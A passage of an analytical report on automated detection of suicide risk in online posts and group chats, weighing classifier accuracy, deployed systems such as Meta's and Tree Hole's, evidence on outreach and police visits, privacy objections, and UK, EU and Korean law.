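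Recognising that someone is writing about suicide is much easier than predicting what they will do. One way to compare the two is by likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. The lexicon had a likelihood ratio of about 300 for recognising suicide-related entries. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies that tried to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records, and found average ratios between 6.5 and 9.9.

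The likelihood ratio gives precision directly if the base rate is in the form of odds:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

Spittal and colleagues considered an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning that an alert multiplies the odds of the outcome by 10. About 16% of people discharged from hospital after self-harm are treated for self-harm again within a year. An alert raises those odds from 0.19 to 1.9, so 66% of alerts would be correct. About 2% of the same patients die by suicide within a year, and 17% of alerts for that outcome would be correct. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, 0.1% would be correct. In a study with equal numbers of cases and controls, 91% would be correct.

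They conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Their evidence comes mostly from hospitals, so private messages could still carry better information. But richer data wouldn't make deaths any more common among chat members, so a chat-based system would need a far higher likelihood ratio to be useful in the general population.

Few researchers have followed people from their online language to a later event. Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) come close in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, which uses data from Bark, a company that monitors school devices and accounts. They compared 227 US pupils who had set off a severe alert about suicide or self-harm with 1,135 others at the same schools. The software had also tracked eight kinds of earlier content, such as bullying, profanity and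 signs of depression. Pupils with at least five of the eight had about 79 times the odds of a later severe alert of pupils with none.

The outcome behind this impressive number was itself an alert about something the pupil had written. Human reviewers confirmed each of these alerts, but nobody checked them against medical records. The same company's software produced both the earlier warnings and the final alert, so a pupil who writes openly and emotionally on a school account would tend to trigger both. Some of the researchers also worked for Bark.

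*Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* (Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues, 2024) used a better outcome, people's own answers about suicidal thoughts. The researchers calculated a risk score from the Twitter posts of 159 students and 307 other adults. Over periods of up to two weeks, changes in the score correlated weakly with changes in the answers (0.27, where 1 would be perfect). The researchers tested many time windows without correcting for the number of tests, so the correlation may be partly due to chance. Suicidal thoughts are also much more common than attempts, and most people who have them don't go on to attempt suicide.

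Changes in emotional tone may give some indication of suicide risk. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, a review of research with phones and wearable sensors, reports that rising anger and falling positive emotion could distinguish suicide attempts from lower-risk states, but that self-focused language didn't do so reliably.

*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) looks most closely at the days before a crisis, but it is also the smallest study. It covers five adolescents from the typing project who went to hospital in a suicidal crisis during the six months of recording. In four of the five, suicide-related language and negative sentiment both rose above the person's own average in the ten days beforehand. The rise in suicide-related language was sharpest in the last five days, and one teenager's rate was 11 times the average on the day before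 admission.

Both signals also rose at times when no crisis followed. Some of the suicidal language near the end may have come after an attempt, as the teenager looked for help, which would be too late to predict the attempt. Treves and colleagues used no statistical model and had no comparison group of teenagers who stayed out of hospital.

That comparison is essential because the event is rare. The project recorded the typing of 208 teenagers for up to six months each, or as many as 3,700 ten-day periods. A rule that caught all five crises and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other periods would give five correct warnings and nearly 190 false ones.

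Two clinicians who read the same entries noticed problems the software missed, such as family conflict and being shut out by friends. One teenager was worried about a friend's suicidal behaviour but never used an explicit word for it, so the lexicon found nothing. A newer model that reads many messages together might detect more of these cases, but it would need testing on people whose later outcomes are known.

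Bloom and colleagues say it is still unknown which kinds of suicide-related language, if any, predict short-term risk. Jokes about suicide might be among the kinds that do.

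## Using such systems: the case for and against

The case for running a detector on live conversations depends on four premises:

1. People at risk show it in what they write.
2. A classifier finds enough of them while there is still time to act.
3. The response helps them.
4. The harm it does, including to people flagged by mistake, is smaller than the benefit.

Many people at risk of suicide write about it, but others write nothing that a reader would notice. Classifiers find most of the messages that trained readers pick out, but the evidence often appears late in a conversation, and in ordinary chat many or most alerts would be false. Detection is probably still worth considering, provided that the response to an alert helps and does little harm, because a better classifier would also deliver a bad response to more people.

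### Who runs such systems, and what follows a flag

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best-known system. According to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI*, its engineers trained an early classifier on posts that friends and relatives had reported and on reviewers' decisions about those posts. The software also used the comments under a post. Facebook (2018) found that in the most serious cases friends tended to ask where the person was, while in less urgent ones they tended to offer to chat at any time. Comments are useful when the post is indirect, because a friend may understand a hint that the software can't.

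According to Meta's *Suicide prevention*, an employee reviews every report, whether it came from software or a worried friend. The person reported may then receive links to helplines and other support. If the reviewer sees an imminent risk, Meta contacts the emergency services, who visit to check on the person. Meta removes posts that promote suicide but lets people write about their own suicidal thoughts, though it tries not to recommend those posts to others.

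*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes how Meta extended the system to teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Software picks out conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. An employee reads each one, and Meta then alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary but doesn't estimate how many. It links the human review to the period when it is still improving detection, so the review may not be permanent. Meta is also building a way to call the emergency services about adults' and teenagers' chatbot conversations.

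*Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (MPR News, 2018) reported that Facebook's software had led to 3,500 reports to emergency responders in a year, or about ten a day. Facebook hadn't deployed it in Europe. Meta now counts over 19,000 referrals worldwide in 2025, about 52 a day, but this includes posts the company became aware of in any way, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure growth in what the software finds. Neither figure measures how many of these people were in danger or how they were a month later.

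Individual successes are easier to find. OECD's *Meta AI Suicide Alert Enables Police to Prevent Suicide in Meerut* (2026) describes how Indian police reached a 25-year-old man within eight minutes of an alert. The summary is machine-written and covers only one case, and news outlets are unlikely to report police visits to people who were never in danger.

In China, volunteers run a project called Tree Hole Action on the microblogging service Weibo. Their software scans the comments in one long-running thread where many people describe suicidal thoughts. It rates each comment from 0 to 10 using hand-written rules and a knowledge graph (a database of linked concepts). The higher ratings depend on how definite a person's plan is and how soon they might act (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021, *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology*).

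Volunteers respond to ratings of 6 or more. If the rating is below 8, they send a private message offering support. If it is 8 or above, they also try to find the person's family and friends and warn them. If someone doesn't reply and their other posts suggest high risk, the volunteers ask the police to step in. A strong wish to die without a known method rates only 5, so a veiled goodbye would probably get no response.

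The researchers checked 16 days of reports, in which the software had given 163 of 21,356 comments a score of 6 or higher. On average, 82% of these warnings were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the software misses some people at high risk, but don't say how many.

Japan's police ask websites to remove material that encourages suicide, and they find people who announce that they plan to kill themselves. The Internet Hotline Center, which works for the police, handles many of the removal requests. The center acts on reports from the public and passes cases to the police, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Police to Crack Down on Fraud-Linked Social Media Posts* (2026). But most reports about suicide have come from professionals. In 2019, a contractor that patrols the internet for the police supplied 2,244 of the 2,629 reports that the center judged to involve suicide-inducing material,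 according to the National Police Agency's *警察庁説明資料* (2020).

The next table gives more recent figures, from the National Police Agency's *警察庁 説明資料* (2025).

| Year | Items judged suicide-inducing | Removal requests | Items removed | People who announced suicide | Judged at risk and dissuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,611 | 2,199 | 942 | 368 | 79 |
| 2022 | 2,690 | 2,687 | 1,634 | 489 | 66 |
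| 2023 | 6,609 | 6,608 | 3,851 | 1,160 | 222 |
| 2024 | 6,582 | 6,359 | 4,986 | 1,267 | 174 |

Websites removed 43% of the items they were asked to remove in 2021 and 78% in 2024. Police also obtained identifying details from websites to find people who had announced suicide, but in 2024 they judged only 174 of 1,267 (14%) to be at risk and talked them out of it. This work is harder to assess than the removals because the agency gives no breakdown of the other 1,093, who might include people who posted hoaxes, people whom officers couldn't find and people who had calmed down.

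It isn't clear how much of this work relies on language models. In July 2026 the agency invited bids for *Provision of services for an environment to determine illegal and harmful information* (2026), a service that uses generative AI to judge whether social media posts are illegal or harmful. The published summary doesn't mention suicide.

South Korea has had a severe shortage of reviewers. Park and colleagues report that one official and fewer than a thousand volunteers moderated suicide-inducing content for the whole country. In the system they propose, a model sorts the posts and a clinically trained moderator reviews anything that looks illegal or harmful before reporting it. The government has since announced round-the-clock AI monitoring of information that induces suicide or self-harm, after which officials would ask platforms to act. Lee's *South Korea steps up cross government response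 to rising teen suicides* also describes a separate AI system for detecting signs of crisis, due by the end of 2026. It is too early for results from these plans.

Telegram, where Wang and colleagues collected SuiChat-CN, relies on blocking groups and channels. The company says on its moderation page that it uses user reports and automated monitoring of the public parts of the app, and it publishes daily counts of the groups and channels it has blocked. Blocking a group may stop inducement there, but it does nothing for a member in distress, who loses the group and may not be offered anything in its place.

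None of the figures from Meta, Tree Hole or the Japanese police is specific to group chats. Tree Hole's comment thread is the closest to one, but most of its comments probably make sense on their own.

### Do the responses help?

The evidence is strongest for helplines that people contact themselves. One study in the 2026 review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* surveyed 13,130 users of a crisis chat service. Among those who were suicidal, two-thirds found the conversation helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end. The study had no comparison group, and people who left the chat upset may have skipped the survey. Still, the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain a drop within one conversation.

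There is also national evidence from the United States. Shastri (2026), in *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years*, reports that nearly 4,400 fewer teenagers and young adults died by suicide than researchers had projected for the period after the 988 Lifeline opened in July 2022. The researchers can't say that the line was the only cause, as the Health Policy Institute of Ohio notes in *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026). The result also depends on their projection of how many would have died without 988.

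Both findings concern people who chose to get in touch. Someone who receives a helpline number because software flagged their message may never call it, or may call and not get an answer. South Korea's 109 helpline answered fewer than half of its daily calls in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Korea Herald's *Korea's suicide fix starts with answering calls*. In that situation, hiring counsellors would probably do more good than sending the helpline more callers.

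The evidence for contacting people who have not asked for help is weaker. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, used a classifier to find Weibo users who had written about suicide, and sent private messages to 12,486 of them. The message offered encouragement, a questionnaire, details of hospitals and helplines, and a conversation with a counsellor. About 44% responded in some way. Of the 1,403 people who gave valid answers to the questionnaire, 90% reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and 52% had never sought help for suicidal thoughts, so the messages reached people whom ordinary services had missed.

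It is much less clear whether the messages helped. Liu and colleagues report that 69% of the 1,403 respondents found the approach acceptable, but they counted any rating of 4 or more on a seven-point scale as acceptance, which includes the midpoint. The average rating was 4.35. People who resented the message were also less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

The researchers compared what people posted in the month before and the month after talking to a counsellor. Words about death fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of all words. Words about the future rose slightly, but both figures round to 0.34%. The study had no control group, and Liu and colleagues warn that the change may be regression to the mean. The classifier flags people when they are writing about suicide, which for many is an unusually bad time, so on average they would write less about death a month later even if nobody had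 contacted them.

Yang and colleagues claim that Tree Hole Action "temporarily prevented 3,629 potential suicides" between July 2018 and December 2020. The number comes from forms on which volunteers rated their own work.

| Level | What the volunteer reported | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent a message and got no reply | 5,283 | 45% |
| 2 | Got a reply, or joined a rescue group | 2,804 | 24% |
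| 3 | Exchanged several messages and eased the person's suicidal mood | 1,969 | 17% |
| 4 | Made personal contact, or contacted family, employer or police | 801 | 7% |
| 5 | Built trust and temporarily prevented a suicide, or joined a rescue | 859 | 7% |

The researchers reached 3,629 by adding levels 3, 4 and 5. More than half of these cases are level 3, where the volunteer reported only an improvement in mood. Without level 3, the total is 1,660, and even that figure is correct only if each person would otherwise have attempted suicide.

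Some people may also have been counted more than once, because every member of a rescue team filled in a form and the paper doesn't mention removing duplicates. Volunteers recorded 7,844 people from January 2019 to March 2020, but the software identified only 3,236 high-risk users over a slightly longer period. Either the volunteers counted many people repeatedly or they contacted thousands whom the software hadn't rated as high-risk. Shine's *Tree Hollow* repeats a later claim of more than 6,000 prevented attempts. Nobody compared later attempts or deaths among people the volunteers reached with those among similar people they didn't reach, so these totals are better evidence of how much work the volunteers did than of how many lives they saved.

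Removal, by contrast, is meant to protect readers. Japan's figures show that websites increasingly comply, but they don't measure whether fewer readers came to harm. Removed material may also reappear elsewhere under another name.

Police visits are the hardest response to assess because they can save a life but also do harm. *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt*, a 2026 study, includes people who felt worse after someone stopped them. For some, being treated badly seemed to contribute to their suicidal thoughts. One described being arrested by police officers who had insisted that he or she mattered. These accounts can't show how common such harm is, and they concern in-person interventions, not visits after an online alert. They are still a good reason to ask people later how a visit went instead of only counting referrals.

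A randomised trial would help most. Withholding help from people who seem to be in danger would be hard to justify, but a service could randomly assign them to receive one of two messages, or either a message or an offer of a counsellor, and ask everyone about suicidal thoughts a month later. Recording hospital visits and deaths as well would take longer and need many more people.

### Objections and how far they can be met

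People who join a group chat haven't agreed to let software assess their mental health. Defenders of detection reply that anyone can read a public group. Liu and colleagues took this view and asked for consent only from people who agreed to take part after receiving the message. But a program that scans every message and keeps a list of people who may be suicidal collects much more information than a stranger who happens to read one message.

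A group could vote to turn on suicide-risk detection and tell new members about it before they post. Letting individuals opt out is harder because the classifier needs the surrounding conversation. If Ben opted out, it would still process his messages whenever a message from Ana triggered an alert. The operator could promise never to assess or contact Ben, but could not promise to keep his messages out of the classifier.

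The privacy objection becomes stronger once other people learn about an alert. BBC News' *The Chinese suicides prevented by AI from afar* reports that in the first Tree Hole rescue, volunteers found the phone number of a student's friend in an old post and passed the information to the student's college. The student had announced that she would kill herself in two days, so many people would accept the intrusion. But if the warning had been wrong, the volunteers would still have told her college that she was suicidal, and she couldn't have undone that. South Korea's plan would also let police and fire services share information with education offices about people who have attempted suicide. This might help a pupil, but it might also single them out for years.

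One answer is to contact the person first and tell others only when the danger seems immediate. Tree Hole does this for most people, since 94% of the high-risk comments it found were rated 6 or 7, below the level at which volunteers look for relatives. Meta alerts the parents of a supervised teenager directly, even when it is unclear what the teenager meant. A parent can often do more than a stranger. But some of the teenagers in Ali and colleagues' study were hiding self-harm from their parents, and an alert could make things worse for a child whose distress comes from home.

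Unwanted contact with the police may also discourage people from asking for help. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) is a guide prepared for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who have been suicidal. Drawing on these consultations, it reports that emergency intervention can be dangerous for minorities who face more police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in hospital against their will. It doesn't estimate how many people do so. The man in India shows why emergency calls should remain an option, but a call should follow a human judgement that someone is in immediate danger. Where a mental health crisis team can come instead of the police, it usually should.

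Moderation can also take away support. Members of these groups comfort one another, sometimes when nobody else is awake. Meta quotes Daniel Reidenberg, the director of a suicide prevention charity, who warns that if people share their pain and a platform removes it, "we've missed a chance to save someone's life". Saltz and Leibowicz similarly argue that a chatbot may cause harm by cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis.

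This objection is a strong argument against deleting messages from people in distress, but a weak one against removing someone who urges others to die. To treat the two differently, a moderator needs a classifier that separates distress from inducement, which SuiChat-CN's single label doesn't allow. Closing a whole group should be a last resort, and members should get a way to reach support before it closes.

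Finally, people who know that software is monitoring a chat may stop writing, move elsewhere or change their words, as Instagram users did when it restricted eating-disorder hashtags. The system would then miss signs of risk, and their friends might too. The number of alerts would also fall, which could be mistaken for success. No one knows how often this happens in chats about suicide. The best protection is probably a response that people don't mind getting, such as a kind message rather than a visit from the police, because they would then have less reason to hide.

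Keeping the system secret would reduce the incentive to hide, but it would make consent impossible and the eventual discovery much worse.

### The law in late 2026

In the United Kingdom, encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime, but being suicidal is not. The Online Safety Act 2023 lists encouraging suicide as a priority offence, and it also created an offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. Platforms must assess the risk that users will encounter content that encourages suicide, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove the content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, has enforced these duties since March 2025 and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

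Services have separate duties to protect children from legal content that encourages or promotes suicide or gives instructions for it. Since July 2025, those that allow such content have had to use effective age checks to keep children from it. Ofcom's measures also include letting children decline group chat invitations, which may protect some of them better than any classifier.

The UK's Online Safety Act doesn't let Ofcom's codes recommend scanning content that users communicate privately. Whether a group is private depends partly on how many people can join, so a chat among six friends probably counts as private and a large open group probably doesn't. Platforms also need reasonable grounds to infer that a message is illegal, including grounds to infer the intent behind it, which is difficult when a coded remark may be a joke. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services should use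 automated tools to find content encouraging suicide, provided that accurate enough tools exist. The evidence on indirect wording is directly relevant to whether they do.

The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users write, but platforms may still search messages voluntarily. If a hosting service suspects a crime that threatens someone's life, it must tell the authorities. This could include inducing suicide where national law makes that a crime. A message that only expresses suicidal thoughts reveals no crime, so the duty wouldn't normally apply. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce serious risks to people's mental well-being.

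Data protection law is a bigger obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. A label such as "ideation" beside a person's name almost certainly qualifies, so an operator needs to rely on one of a few exceptions. Explicit consent is the clearest. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person can't give consent, and a member who is typing at that moment probably can. Another exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but someone who writes "I'm so tired" in an open group hasn't made public what a system infers about their mental health. A national law that serves a substantial public interest could provide a firmer basis.

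The GDPR also restricts the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect people. Having a person review each case before anyone calls the police is therefore a legal safeguard as well as a practical one.

South Korea goes furthest in regulating the content itself. Since 2019, its suicide prevention law has banned distributing information that actively encourages or helps suicide, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. The ban covers invitations to die together, whose writers may need help themselves. The same law lets rescue services ask online companies for the details of someone in urgent danger, which gives officials a lawful way to send help.

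### What indirect wording changes in practice

A service shouldn't use one threshold for everything. Suppose the classifier gives a probability p that someone is at risk. Let B be the benefit of responding to a person who is, and H the harm of responding to one who isn't. Responding is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means

p > H / (H + B)

If a helpline message does 20 times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one, the service should send it whenever p, the probability that the case is true, is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a police visit does only twice as much good as harm, the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but using the formula requires the operator to state them. Anything that makes a visit less frightening lowers H, the harm done in a false case, and so allows earlier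 action.

The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. In SuiChat-CN, models recognised attempts less often when the wording was mostly indirect. If a model also gives such messages lower probabilities than it should, a threshold that works for explicit messages will miss too many indirect ones. The operator should therefore check the probabilities separately for each class and each kind of wording.

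Lowering the threshold catches more hints, but someone has to read the extra alerts. The next table estimates how long this would take, based on the results that Song and colleagues got with their balanced and ultra-sensitive prompts. It assumes that 44 of 10,000 daily messages hint at suicide and that a reviewer needs two minutes to read each alert in context. The 0.44% rate is the share of suicide-related entries in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*.

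| Model and prompt | Hints found, of 44 | False alerts | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced | 23 | 1,394 | 47 |
| GPT-5, ultra-sensitive | 44 | 8,164 | 274 |
| GPT-4o mini, balanced | 41 | 597 | 21 |
| GPT-4o mini, ultra-sensitive | 43 | 5,376 | 181 |

With GPT-5, the sensitive prompt finds about 21 more hints than the balanced prompt but adds 226 hours of reading, or about 11 hours for each extra hint. With GPT-4o mini, the balanced prompt already finds nearly all the hints, so the sensitive prompt adds fewer than two, each requiring about 90 more hours of reading. The false-alarm rates come from Reddit posts and the detection rates from texts that a language model wrote, so real chats would give different numbers. But an operator can do the same calculation with its own data before deciding how sensitive its system should be.

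A more precise filter can save time without missing more people. In the typing study, the lexicon and GPT-4o mini had the same recall, but at two minutes per alert, reading the lexicon's alerts would take 22 hours for every 100,000 entries, compared with 35 hours for GPT-4o mini's.

The operator should publish error rates that are as specific as its thresholds. For each class, it should report misses and false alarms separately for explicit and indirect wording, and include the cases where the model gave no answer. The Digital Services Act sets a precedent by requiring the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language.

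Measuring misses takes a lot of time, because someone must read messages that the system did not flag. At the typing study's rates, a random sample of 5,000 unflagged entries would contain only about three that the lexicon had missed, and reading the whole sample at ten seconds per entry would take about 14 hours. Reviewers could find more misses by also checking conversations in which friends suddenly sound worried, the signal that Facebook used. Those conversations would help reviewers discover new code words but not estimate recall, since they leave out everyone whose friends noticed nothing.

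New words should go into the lexicon on a regular schedule, each with a date and an example of harmless use. People who know the community should help decide what the words mean. In the Korean project, even medical experts couldn't classify some posts about games and comics. Former members might recognise the meaning at once, but they need pay, support and the freedom to stop, because reading the posts could be painful for them. The lexicon should stay private, since publishing it would show people which words to avoid and might teach others new ones.

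Human reviewers need to understand the original language of the chats. A person who reads only a machine translation can approve a mistake without noticing it. GPT-4, for example, translated a Korean invitation to die together as an everyday request. Meta plans to offer its parent alerts worldwide by the end of 2026, with a person reading each flagged chat. How well that works outside English will depend on whether the reviewers know local teenage slang. A service that can't find such reviewers for a language should limit its automatic response to offering support.

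Before anyone deploys such a system, they should test it on something harder than SuiChat-CN. The test should not mark which message is suspicious. It should include code words that first appeared after the newest training data and lexicon entry, so that the model can't score well by having seen them before. It should also include the same words used innocently, and sad conversations in which nobody is suicidal.
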